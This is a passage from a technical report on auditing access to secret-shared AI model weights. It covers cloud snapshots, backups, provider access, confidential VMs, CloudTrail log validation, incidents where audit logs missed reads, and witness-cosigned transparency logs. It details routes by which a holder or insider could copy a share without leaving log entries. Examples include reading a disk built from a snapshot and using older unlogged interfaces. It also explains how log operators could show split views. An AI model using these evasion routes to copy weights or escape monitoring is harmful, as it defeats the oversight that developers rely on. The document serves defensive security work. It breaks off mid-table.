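Turning on data events would not necessarily reveal the theft. If someone in A's own account read the snapshot block by block, 8 TB would take about 15.3 million reads, and an auditor could hardly overlook that many entries. If the second account read the blocks, A would receive none of those entries. The reads would also go unlogged if the thief built a disk from the snapshot and read that instead, because CloudTrail's block-read events cover only requests to the snapshot service.

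A copy within A's own account can leave even fewer traces, because the thief doesn't need to share anything and can create the new disk while starting a new server. AWS notes that a disk created this way has no creation event of its own, so an investigator has to look for the server's launch instead.

These few events are still useful. A server that only stores a share needs few snapshots, so even one unexplained entry would be worth investigating. The provider writes the entry, so someone with root access on server A can't delete it from there. This helps a great deal against an intruder or a rogue administrator, provided somebody outside their control gets the events within 90 days. It helps less against A as a whole, because A can avoid the snapshot service by copying the share from inside its own server, where it decides what to log.

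### Backups

If backup software runs on server A and opens the share as a file, A's kernel can record the read, as in the entry for backup-1 on 17 March in the earlier example. If the backup product instead copies the share from a snapshot without going through A, A's log won't show the read. Many organisations would prefer the snapshot method because it puts no load on the server.

Backup products need their own credentials, which can carry broad permissions. Veeam's *Snapshot Permissions* lists those its product requires on Google Cloud, including permission to create and delete snapshots and to change who has access to them. For an older release, Veeam also asked for permission to create, change and delete the rules that send log entries to other destinations. Judging by these permissions, someone who took over an account with both sets could have copied the share and stopped the evidence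 from reaching an outside auditor.

The platform would attribute a snapshot taken through the backup product to that product's account, which takes snapshots regularly, so an unauthorised copy would look much like a scheduled one. To identify the person behind it, an investigator would need the backup product's own log. The backup administrators usually run that log and may also be able to restore the copy.

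A share changes only when the developer replaces it, and this unusual stability could help an auditor. The AWS service lets backup software list the blocks that differ between two snapshots and copy only those. The first backup would need to read all 15.3 million blocks, but later ones should read very few. If A has turned on data events, a second full read would stand out even if the usual backup account made it.

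Retention is a separate problem because erasing a share from a server does not erase it from the server's backups. Re-sharing the weights makes old shares useless only if holders erase every copy. If each holder keeps backups for a year, the old shares, 82 and 55, could remain in storage for months after the developer has replaced them. The developer would need a list of every backup and its expiry date, and would have to trust the holders to make it complete.

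Encryption can shorten this period, depending on who holds the key. If the backup product encrypts its copies under its own key, whoever controls the product can read them until they expire. If the server encrypts its share first and the backup contains only the encrypted share, destroying the last copy of the share's encryption key makes every backup unreadable at once. With accountable decryption, the log service could do this by deleting its part of the key, provided A never saved the complete key.

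### What each record covers

The table compares the four paths for a virtual machine without encrypted memory. If A owns the platform, "the provider" in the fourth column means A.

| Path | Server A's own log | Platform's log | Who controls the platform's log | What encryption changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor reads memory | Nothing | Whatever the operator records about its staff | The provider | Disk encryption changes nothing; memory encryption prevents the read if the hypervisor lacks the key |
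| Live migration | Perhaps a notice or a clock jump, but no read | On Google Cloud, one event per migration | The provider, which shows it to the customer | The same as for a hypervisor read |
| Disk snapshot | Nothing | Creation and sharing; reads of the contents only in some cases, and often not by default | The provider writes it; A's account administrators choose the optional records and how long to keep them | With platform encryption, permission to use the key is enough; with a key kept only on the server, the copy is unreadable |
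| Backup | A read if the software runs on the server, otherwise nothing | Creation of the snapshot, plus the backup product's log | The provider and A's backup administrators | Whoever has the backup's key can read it until it expires |

### Platforms designed without operator access

Cloud providers dispute that their staff can read customers' memory at will, and AWS makes the most developed case. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, moves networking, storage and management onto separate hardware and leaves only a small hypervisor on the main processor. AWS states that no person or system can log in to the physical hosts, read the memory of customers' servers or read their encrypted disks. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and which can't reach customers' data. Because of these restrictions, AWS engineers can't examine the affected machine when a subtle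 fault appears, and have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate hardware.

AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, concluded that the design fully supported seven claims, including that employees can't log in to hosts, that no administrative command can reach customers' content and that AWS logs every use of those commands. Operators need short-lived credentials for each request, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect. The design also forbids operators from moving a customer's data to another server, which is relevant to migration as well as direct reads.

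The review is weaker evidence than AWS's summaries of it might suggest. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi writes that NCC Group and others "independently validated" the approach. But the reviewers, Redford and Kuan, relied mostly on interviews with AWS engineers and documents AWS supplied, and did no hands-on testing. They did not evaluate the hypervisor, the special hardware or the physical security of the data centres. They also say they can't vouch that the system AWS built matches the design they reviewed.

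AWS has since begun to fill part of that gap. Saidi describes a hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, and for which AWS has a mathematical proof of isolation. The component became available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The proof establishes that the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine do not let any unauthorised party read its private data, assuming that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

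That is much stronger evidence than an interview-based review, though it covers one processor family and not yet every operation. A proof about the code also doesn't show which code a particular machine is running, so customers depend on AWS for that. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an outside analysis of a related AWS product, lists the hypervisor as something users must trust.

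Wilke says that providers can access everything, and AWS says that nobody can. Both may be right, because AWS is describing the tools its employees have, while the company as a whole designs the hardware and signs the software, so it could presumably build a new tool. Redford and Kuan argue that a malicious operator or developer could not slip such a function past the review process, and that AWS has no business reason to want one. According to slides AWS (2026) presented at an industry conference, the limits on operators are also part of its service terms, so breaking them would breach a contract. A frontier model's developer has to decide whether incentives and a contract are enough to protect a share of the model. If they are, the gap beneath the server becomes much smaller.

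The record of administrative commands adds no independent evidence on this point. According to Redford and Kuan, AWS writes it to a log that the Nitro development team created and manages. If AWS wanted to hide a read, it would control both the tool and the record.

Nitro also does not restrict the customer's own snapshots. AWS offers these as a feature, so an administrator in A's account can copy the disk no matter how well AWS has locked out its own staff.

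### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine is meant to remove the need to trust the provider's hypervisor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have the keys. The hypervisor still assigns the memory, but it gets only encrypted data when it reads a block. The processor also detects attempts to alter or rearrange the memory. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to GPUs and the links between them, so it covers a model's weights throughout the computation.

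On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read the share without involving any program on A, so a log inside the server would miss the read. On a confidential one, as long as the protection holds, every read of the share in memory has to go through software inside the virtual machine, where a logger could record it. An attestation lets the developer check that this software is a version it has approved, with logging built in and no way for A's administrators to turn it off. The log can still miss reads that the approved software doesn't report, but neither the provider nor A can bypass it by reading the memory from outside the virtual machine.

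Live migration is also mostly unavailable for confidential virtual machines. Google supports it only for those that use AMD's SEV technology on certain machine types, and its two pages on the subject differ slightly on which ones.

Encrypting memory does not protect data that the server has written to disks or backups. The server also has to encrypt the share itself, with a key that it receives only after attestation. Binding each share to particular secure hardware in this way would make a stolen snapshot or backup unreadable on any other machine.

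*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a newer AMD version of the protection, cites a 2024 attack called WeSee that broke it using malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the protected memory of current Intel and AMD processors. Intel (2025) replied that its products are not designed to resist such attacks, and SecurityWeek reported the same position from AMD.

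Graphics chips have a similar limit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's system, notes that the system's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip's package. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for AI systems that must withstand the most capable state attackers, calls for accelerators (the chips that run AI models) that protect the weights even under physical attack. It states that commercial threat models exclude such attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. A successful attack on the main processor could therefore expose weights on the graphics chip too. The draft warns that new security features take years to develop, so developers can't expect a quick fix.

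The server's location therefore matters as much as its chip. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that these physical attacks require installing a device in the machine, which is harder in a tightly guarded data centre. If A keeps a confidential server in its own building, A has all the access and time it needs. If A rents the server from a cloud provider, A's staff normally can't touch the machine, and the provider's staff can touch it but have no legitimate way to read its memory. A physical attack would then need help from someone at the provider.

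This also helps when two holders rent from the same company. If both use confidential virtual machines and encrypt their disks with keys the company doesn't have, the company would have to break the protection on both servers to get the two shares.

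## Cloud audit trails and incidents in which they missed reads

If holder A rents its storage, the cloud provider records who reads it, and A's administrators can't keep a read out of the record by changing the software on their own server. An auditor can verify that nobody has altered the record since the provider delivered it. In several recent incidents, however, the relevant reads never appeared in the customer's log.

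### One read of a stored share

Suppose A keeps its 8 TB share in S3, Amazon's file storage service, as 8,000 files of one gigabyte each. On 9 March, admin-2 downloads one of them. CloudTrail classes the download as a data event, so it makes an entry only if A has turned on data events for that storage. The entry would include these fields:

| Field | Example | What it tells an auditor |
|---|---|---|
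| Event time | 9 March, 14:10:22 | When AWS handled the request |
| Event name | GetObject | That it was a download |
| User identity | admin-2, with the ID of its access key | Which account made the request |
| Source address | An internet address | Where the request came from |
| User agent | A command-line tool | Which program the requester claims to have used |
| Request parameters | The storage container and file name | Which part of the share it was |
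| Bytes transferred | 1,000,000,000 | That the whole file left storage |
| Request and event IDs | Two long codes | How to find the same request in other logs |

The log entry has no field for the reason a file was accessed. A would have to keep its approvals somewhere else, and the auditor would have to match them to the entries. The entry also doesn't show where the file went next. If admin-2 downloaded it to another server that A rents, the source address in the entry is that server's.

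Downloading the whole share takes at least 8,000 requests, each of which leaves a log entry. At AWS's long-standing price of 10 cents per 100,000 data events, recording them all would cost less than a cent, so cost is a weak reason to leave data events off.

A download can leave a second record if A encrypts the files with a main key in AWS's key service. S3 must then call the key service to decrypt the file's data key. CloudTrail logs this call by default as a management event, and the entry normally identifies the file. But A can save money by choosing an option that lets S3 reuse one key for many files. This produces fewer entries, and they identify only the storage container. Developers that want the second record should ask A to leave this option off.

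Google Cloud and Azure can produce similar entries, but their defaults differ.

| Provider | Log entry for downloading a stored file | Log entry for decrypting with a stored key |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Off by default | On by default |
| Google Cloud | Off by default | Off by default |
| Azure | Off by default | Off by default |

Google Cloud records both kinds of entry in its Data Access logs. Each entry includes the account's email address, the caller's internet address, the operation and the file or key. On Azure, a storage entry identifies the user only if they logged in through Entra, Microsoft's identity service. If they used the storage account's master key instead, the entry doesn't name them, and several administrators may know that key.

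Azure customers usually keep encryption keys and passwords in a separate service, Key Vault. *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have* (TobyG, 2026) explains that without Key Vault's own audit log, an investigator can see from the ordinary sign-in logs that a program obtained permission to contact the vault, but not which secrets it read. If A kept the 32-byte key to its share in Key Vault without that audit log, the remaining logs could miss the most important read, that of the key itself.

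### Access by the provider's staff

Google and Microsoft offer customers some record of what the provider's employees do. Google's Access Transparency logs, which customers have to turn on, record when Google staff access a customer's content. An entry lists the file or other resource, the action, the country of the employee's office and a reason, such as a support request from the customer. Google doesn't log access that the law forbids it to disclose, or routine automated jobs.

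Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer for approval before a Microsoft engineer accesses their data to solve a support problem. The customer has four days to approve or reject the request, and both the request and the decision appear in the customer's Activity Log. Microsoft lists exceptions for emergencies outside its standard procedures, legal demands, and engineers who come across customer data by accident while repairing the platform.

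Both products cover employees who use the approved tools, so they would help the developer find out that a support engineer had opened A's storage. They would not help against the provider itself, because it controls both kinds of record.

### How CloudTrail validation works

CloudTrail delivers its log files to a storage container that the customer chooses, where the customer's administrators may be able to edit or delete them. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes a feature that detects such changes using SHA-256 hashes and RSA signatures.

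Every hour, CloudTrail delivers a digest file. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, it contains the names and hashes of the log files delivered in the past hour and the signature of the previous digest. CloudTrail stores each digest's own signature in the file's metadata. The digests therefore form a chain, like the hash chains described earlier.

AWS supplies a command that validates the chain, but an auditor who doesn't want to rely on AWS's program can write their own. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* sets out the steps for one digest:

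1. Get the fingerprint of the key that signed the digest.
2. Download AWS's public keys for that period and pick the one with the same fingerprint.
3. Hash the digest file, and combine the hash with other fields from the digest to rebuild the text that AWS signed.
4. Verify the signature with the public key.
5. Hash each log file that the digest lists, in uncompressed form, and compare the result with the hash in the digest.

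The auditor then moves to the previous digest and repeats the steps, back to the start of the period.

Suppose the download of 9 March is in a log file that CloudTrail delivered at 14:15, and the digest for that hour arrived at 15:00. If admin-2 edits the log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If admin-2 also edits the digest, its signature becomes invalid, and admin-2 can't produce a new one without AWS's private key. If admin-2 deletes both files, the next digest still contains the missing digest's signature. AWS states that its validation command detects changed or deleted log files, changed or deleted digests, and combinations of the two.

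Admin-2 could also delete every digest from 15:00 onwards, so that no later digest refers to a missing one. But CloudTrail delivers digests even in hours without activity, so the auditor would notice the missing hours. Sealing a log at fixed times has the same advantage on a quiet share server.

Validation is on by default for trails that customers create in AWS's web console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. Customers who use the command line have to request it. If A turns validation off for a week, CloudTrail makes no digests for that week, and nobody can later validate that week's log files. AWS's validation command checks only the log files that a digest lists, so it would ignore a false log file that A added to the container.

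### What a valid signature leaves open

A chain of valid digests proves that the log files are the ones CloudTrail delivered, but not that they contain an entry for every read. If A never turned on data events, CloudTrail would produce a year of valid digests without recording any downloads.

The developer can partly guard against this, because changing which events a trail records is itself a management event. If A turned data events off on 8 March and back on on 10 March, two entries would show it. The developer would need the trail's settings from the first day and would have to look for such changes, because the validation command doesn't check for them.

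AWS says it is computationally infeasible to change, delete or forge log files without detection. That applies to everyone except AWS, which records the events and holds the private key that signs the digests. If AWS left out an event before hashing the log file, every validation step would still succeed, so an auditor can't use AWS's signature to test AWS's honesty, just as the developer can't use A's signature to test A's. There is no evidence that AWS has ever left out an event in this way.

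The signature is still valuable in a dispute with A, because A can't forge it and A's managers can't order AWS to sign a different digest. The developer has to trust AWS, which probably has no interest in A's share, instead of trusting A. This fails if the cloud provider also holds a share or is helping someone who does.

### Write-once storage

Validation detects a missing log file but doesn't restore it. Cloud storage can also block deletion of a file until a set date. S3's version of this, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, only users with a special permission can delete or overwrite a locked file. In compliance mode, not even the account's root user can delete the file or shorten its retention period, but the customer can still get rid of it by closing the AWS account.

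Azure similarly distinguishes between unlocked and locked retention policies. Administrators can shorten or remove an unlocked policy, which is meant for testing, but can only lengthen a locked one. Google Cloud lets customers lock the retention policy of a storage container, after which they can't shorten or remove it. All three providers also let customers place a hold on a file for as long as a legal case lasts. The customer can lift the hold at any time, so a hold alone would not stop a dishonest holder from deleting the file.

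Only the strict modes help share holders much. Governance mode may stop admin-2, but A's managers can give somebody permission to override it. With compliance mode and a five-year retention period, A can show the developer that its log files from March will exist until 2031, whatever A later decides. The retention period should be long because a stolen share remains useful for as long as the developer keeps using the same shares. By default, Google Cloud keeps Data Access logs for only 30 days, which may pass before anyone suspects a theft.

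Write-once storage protects a log file only after the file arrives, and it preserves the file even if entries are false or missing. CloudTrail usually delivers events within about five minutes but doesn't guarantee this, and a fault before delivery can lose entries.

### Storm-0558, 2023

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading email on Microsoft's cloud. It had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that the group had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

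The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June and alerted Microsoft the next day. The decisive record was a log entry that Microsoft's email service makes when a program accesses messages. The department's security team had written its own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries of this type. At the time, Microsoft provided these entries only to customers with its more expensive licences, so victims with cheaper licences depended on somebody else to discover the theft. In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would give more customers access to the entries at no extra cost.

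A log of reads did reveal the intrusion, about a month after it began. But the investigation found no record of the theft of the key that made the intrusion possible. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could show the group taking the file. In March 2024 it added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

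For secret-shared weights, the key to an encrypted share is comparable to the signing key because it is small and may be copied years before anyone uses it. If A's logs from that time no longer exist, an investigator who finds the stolen weights may be unable to determine who took the key from A or when.

### Microsoft's lost logs, September 2024

In a case that involved no attacker, Microsoft told customers that a bug had interrupted the collection of some of its cloud logs from 2 to 19 September 2024. A change to the logging service had caused some of the programs that upload log data to get stuck. They stored entries locally for a while and then overwrote the oldest ones, so some data was permanently lost.

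The affected records included Entra's sign-in logs and data for Sentinel, which many customers use to search their logs for attacks. Microsoft's engineers found the fault, and the company said the fault was unrelated to a security breach. Microsoft also said it had notified all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies that were missing data and had not been notified.

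The bug shows that an entry can disappear between the event and the customer's copy of the log. Signed digests would not have exposed the loss, because a provider can hash and sign only the entries it receives. Without numbered events like WinSeal's, customers had to rely on Microsoft to tell them that entries were missing.

On a share server with a few reads a month, two and a half weeks without an entry would have looked perfectly normal.

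### The Entra flaw disclosed in 2025

In September 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described a flaw he had found in Entra that July. Microsoft's services used internal tokens, called actor tokens, to act on behalf of users. An older interface to Entra's directories didn't properly check which customer a token came from, so an attacker could have impersonated almost anyone in another organisation's directory, including its most powerful administrators.

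Mollema found that a victim would have had no record of an attacker reading its data. Requests for the tokens produced no log entries, and neither did reads through the older interface. The data included users' personal details, the permissions of other programs and recovery keys for encrypted disks. Changes did produce log entries, but these would have attributed the change to a real administrator of the victim organisation, although investigators could search for an unusual display name.

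Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it within days. The company said it had found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers can't repeat that search because their logs did not record such reads. No outsider has examined Microsoft's records, so the finding is reassuring only to those who trust them to be complete.

### Azure API Management, November 2026

In the most recent case, the Norwegian energy company Equinor announced on 17 November 2026 that it had discovered an ongoing attack on some of its IT systems (Digi.no, *Equinor rammet av cyberangrep*, 2026). The next day, Equinor said it was still working to "neutralise the attack" (Antoniuk, *Cyberattack hits Norwegian energy giant Equinor, disrupting internal services*, 2026). It didn't say how it had detected the attackers or how they had got in. Skagerak Energi, a Norwegian electricity producer, also disclosed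 an attack that day.

The cause was a flaw in Azure API Management, a Microsoft service that controls access to a company's other software. It often has to store the passwords and keys of the systems behind it so that it can pass on requests. Zorz (2026) reports in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* that Microsoft's advisory to customers said it had identified a "security issue" on 18 November and closed the access path the next day. Microsoft had also found that an unauthorised party might have accessed some customers' credentials. In the advisory, Microsoft said the flaw affected only the older "Classic" versions, mainly where customers hadn't followed its recommended network settings or had stored secrets in the service itself.

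Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* that Norway's National Security Authority credited the energy sector with discovering the flaw, with Equinor playing a key role. The discovery therefore seems to have come from a victim noticing an attack on its systems, not from Microsoft's records of who had read customers' secrets.

Those customers wanted to know whether anyone had read their secrets. TobyG answered that most could not find out from their logs. Microsoft had not named the route the attackers used, but independent researchers pointed to an older management interface that doesn't use Entra or Azure's normal permissions and writes nothing to the Activity Log. If the researchers are right, neither the break-in nor the reading of secrets left an entry in that log.

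Other logs could still record what the attackers did next. If they used a stolen password to log in as one of a customer's programs, the sign-in logs would normally record it. The logs might also record any new passwords or permissions the attackers created. Only optional logs would record the use of stolen keys for the customer's own services. A customer that found nothing could conclude that nobody had made obvious use of its secrets in Azure, but not that nobody had copied them.

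Given this uncertainty, the Norwegian authority told everyone using the service to assume that their secrets were compromised and to replace them all, according to Zorz. Closing the access path did not cancel credentials that the attackers already had. Microsoft's *Rotating credentials in Azure API Management* (2026), a public guide dated 21 November, warns that entering a new value in the service doesn't revoke the old credential at the system that issued it. Antoniuk noted that the guide didn't explicitly acknowledge the flaw.

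Microsoft published a security bulletin on 3 December that confirmed active exploitation, according to CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Microsoft Azure* (2026), a French government notice. Microsoft's short description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-139934* (2026), attributes the flaw to "incorrect authorization" and doesn't identify the interface. CESNET's *Microsoft fixes an actively exploited vulnerability in Azure API Management* reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The researchers' explanation fits the public facts, but Microsoft has neither confirmed nor rejected it in these statements.

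Equinor said, "There is no indication that data has been stolen or altered." The company may have had better logs than most customers, and it knows far more about the attack than outsiders do. But if the attackers read secrets through an interface without logging, a customer's Activity Log would not show it. Another customer, Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, faced the same problem. iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?* reports that he thought his site had probably escaped, and called Microsoft's notice "infuriatingly vague".

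In both this incident and the Entra flaw, the suspected or proven route was an older interface that the provider had kept running alongside a better-logged one. Before storing a share with a provider, a developer should ask for a list of every interface that can reach the share and a test log entry from each. If an interface produces no entry, the provider should disable it for the developer's account.

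### Why the cases give no miss rate

These four cases show that audit trails can miss reads even when nobody has tampered with the log. The Storm-0558 case also shows that a log of reads can expose skilled intruders. Such cases can't be used to calculate how often logs fail, because incidents are reported only if someone discovers them.

Suppose that attackers read stored keys ten times in a year without leaving a log entry, and that investigators discover four of the thefts by other means. The public would see four case reports, just as it would if there had been 1,000 such thefts and investigators had discovered four. Six thefts would remain undiscovered in the first case and 996 in the second, but nobody could tell from the reports, however detailed, which case had occurred.

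Successes are also missing from the public record. If a log entry leads a company to an intruder within an hour, the company may fix the problem and never mention it. The proportion of published cases in which logs failed could therefore overestimate or underestimate the true failure rate.

All four cases involve Microsoft, but it would also be wrong to infer from this that its logs are worse than its competitors'. Microsoft has an enormous number of customers, and researchers and governments watch it closely. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports attacks on AWS customers in which the attackers reached production secrets and gaps in CloudTrail affected detection.

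Measuring a miss rate requires a known number of reads. An auditor could have somebody read test files at secret times, through every interface on the provider's list, and count how many reads appear in the log. If 1,000 test reads all produced entries, the miss rate on those routes would very likely be below 0.3%. This result would not apply to interfaces missing from the list, and the Entra and API Management cases suggest that those interfaces are the danger.

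Passive pooling would probably be even less likely than these intrusions to appear in case reports. The victims of those intrusions, the State Department and Equinor, could examine their own systems and had every reason to raise the alarm. When A and B copy their own shares, the victim is the developer, which can see nothing of their systems except the logs they agree to provide.

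## Public transparency logs and outside witnesses in operation

A log of share reads is useful to the developer only if the holder's equipment, the developer and any auditor all see the same entries. Websites and software publishers have a similar problem, and for more than a decade they have addressed it with transparency logs, which are Merkle-tree logs that outsiders can check. More recently, independent witnesses have begun to countersign the checkpoints of some of these logs.

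### One log, two versions

Suppose a device at holder A decrypts the share only after getting proof that the request is in a log, as in Ryan's design. On 9 March, admin-2 makes a request, and the log's operator helps A hide it. The operator creates a split view by showing the device and the developer different logs, each with four entries. The second entry is admin-2's request in the device's log and a routine test in the developer's. Both logs have valid signatures, and the operator can extend both for years with valid proofs.

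The operator can never merge the two versions, because each reader demands proof that every new checkpoint extends the last one. If the developer ever sees the device's checkpoint, it can prove the deception to anyone, because the same operator will have signed two different roots for a log of four entries. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes three ways to make such a comparison possible. Readers can compare checkpoints directly, query the log anonymously so that the operator doesn't know which version to show, or rely on a third party that signs only one version. The first two suit a messaging service with many users. A share log might have only two readers, one of them in the holder's building, so a third party is more practical.

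### How witnesses countersign a log

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that outside witnesses sign each new statement before anyone relies on it. The authority making the statement, such as a log operator, sends it to a published list of witnesses and attaches their signatures, called cosignatures. Readers can verify these offline, so the method works even if an attacker controls their internet connection. An attacker who has stolen the authority's key must also control enough witnesses or show the false statement to an honest witness, which risks exposure.

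The CoSi protocol combines all the witnesses' cosignatures into one signature of about 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. A share log would need only a few witnesses, and the protocol now in use attaches each witness's signature separately.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the present procedure. If a witness last signed a log at six entries and the log now has eight, the exchange goes as follows:

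1. The log operator sends the witness the old size, a consistency proof and the signed checkpoint for eight entries.
2. The witness verifies the operator's signature, using a list of the logs it supports and their public keys.
3. It checks that the last checkpoint it signed for this log had six entries. If not, it refuses and replies with the correct size.
4. It verifies the proof that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one.
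5. It saves the new checkpoint and returns its cosignature, which includes the time.

The witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, and it doesn't receive the entries. It must compare a new checkpoint with the stored one and save the new one in a single operation. Otherwise, if checkpoints for seven and eight entries arrived together, it could sign both but save the seven-entry one last. A dishonest operator could then replace entry 8 and get the witness to sign a second, conflicting eight-entry checkpoint.

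A single cosignature is weak evidence. A witness's first signature on a log is trivial because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures on software and other data. Later signatures show only that nobody has presented a conflicting version of the log to that witness.

The operator can also deceive the developer without creating two versions of the log. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack in which the operator keeps giving one reader an old checkpoint while the log grows. For example, the developer might see the log as it stood on 3 March, while the device gets a properly witnessed checkpoint that includes the request of 9 March. Both checkpoints are genuine, so the developer cannot prove misconduct afterwards.

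The time on each cosignature helps with this because the developer can reject checkpoints older than, say, a day. Monitors, the parties that read a log's entries, also need the same view as everyone else, but the protocol still lists the mechanism for this as unfinished. The developer and the device should also require the same witnesses. According to another message on Sigsum's list, if they trusted entirely different witnesses, the operator could show each group a different version of the log without anyone noticing.

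### Requiring three signatures out of five

Suppose five witnesses sign checkpoints of the log, and both the device and the developer accept a checkpoint signed by any three of them. In a split view, an attacker shows the device and the developer different versions of the log, which requires three signatures on each version, or six in total. An honest witness signs only one version, so five honest witnesses supply at most five signatures and the attack fails.

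If W3 is dishonest, the operator can show one version to W1 and W2 and the other to W4 and W5, and have W3 sign both. A single dishonest witness is therefore enough to give each version three signatures.

If readers require signatures from k of the n witnesses, an operator needs 2k signatures to show them two conflicting versions of the log. It can collect at most n + d if d witnesses sign both versions, so the attack takes at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. An outage occurs if at least n − k + 1 witnesses fail or refuse to sign, because fewer than k remain.

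| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses needed for an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Niels Möller found that a log can resist both split views and stoppages caused by dishonest witnesses only if more than two thirds of its witnesses must sign. With five witnesses, that means requiring four signatures, which tolerates one dishonest witness. A log needs at least four witnesses to tolerate even one dishonest one. McMillion's draft standard for messaging sets a lower minimum, a majority of the third parties, which allows three out of five. That threshold prevents split views only if all five witnesses behave correctly.

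A witness can also cause this problem by accident. If it loses its records and restarts from zero, it will accept whichever version it sees next, so it may sign both. Under a three-out-of-five policy, one such fault would let a dishonest operator collect enough signatures for both versions.

Raising the witness threshold makes outages more likely. While preparing a software release, Simon Josefsson asked on Sigsum's mailing list whether he should require all of his witnesses instead of three out of five. A respondent warned that a single offline witness could then cause trouble at his next release. For a share holder, the same outage could stop the whole jointly run model.

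The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. ArmoredWitness is a small open-source device that runs witness software. When transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* described the project, custodians around the world had 15 of these devices. The article counts all 15 as one "reputational unit" because a single Google team, TrustFabric, operates them. They would protect against the failure of one device or custodian, but they should count as one witness when assessing the risk of collusion.

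### What is running in 2026

Certificate Transparency is by far the largest of these systems. Each certificate carries receipts, the logs' signed promises to include it. Chrome requires receipts from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and the logs must be run by at least two operators. Firefox has required receipts on desktop computers since version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

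Chrome's policy does not require cosignatures from witnesses, so its protection against split views depends largely on the logs being run by separate operators. Syta and colleagues noted in 2015 that an attacker who secretly controlled one certificate authority's key and two logs' keys could defeat the system.

Google plans a replacement that uses outside signatures directly. In a Merkle Tree Certificate, the certificate authority signs the root of a log and the website presents proof that its entry is in that log, so a certificate can't exist without an entry. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, writes that Chrome intends to require a second signature from a mirror run by a separate organisation. The mirror holds a copy of the log, so the entries stay visible if the authority's own system fails. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe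 HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates for early 2027 and wider participation for the third quarter of that year. The format is still an IETF draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026).

Each entry in the Go checksum database gives the name and version of a module written in the Go programming language and a hash of its contents, so that everyone who downloads that version can check that they have the same code. The first logs covered by OmniWitness, TrustFabric's earlier witness software, included this database, Sigsum and the software-signing log Sigstore.

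Sigsum made witnesses part of its design from the start. According to Sigsum, witnesses in the first version fetch a checkpoint at least once a minute and refuse any more than five minutes old. A publisher waits up to ten minutes for the cosignatures and then distributes them with the software, so users can verify everything offline. A share server that rarely restarts could tolerate the same delay.

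Many logs can use the same witnesses, and operators have begun to build a public network of them, but it isn't yet ready for important work. Google lists a development witness, which it warns might lose its data without notice, and a staging witness (for the last stage of testing before full service). It says its production witness is still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging system, which has monitoring but no pager alerts, and "decent odds of encountering bugs".

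IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a similar situation. IPng runs a testing witness and a staging witness on a best-effort basis and promises to support them until December 2029, but its production witness has no launch date. IPng has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, which is ample capacity for a share log. A share log that published a checkpoint every 15 minutes would send each witness 96 requests a day.

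Key transparency applies the idea to encrypted messaging. A messaging service could read a user's messages by secretly giving their contacts a false encryption key. If the service has to put every key in a log, the user's app can look for keys that the user didn't add. In one arrangement in McMillion's draft, an outside auditor downloads the log and signs its root at regular intervals, and the service passes these signatures to users. The auditor may lag behind the log, but only up to a fixed limit. In another, the outside party stores and runs most of the log itself. Both arrangements depend on the service and the outside party not colluding, and the draft recommends that apps also let users make their own comparisons.

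### How public logs have failed

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures of public Certificate Transparency logs from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
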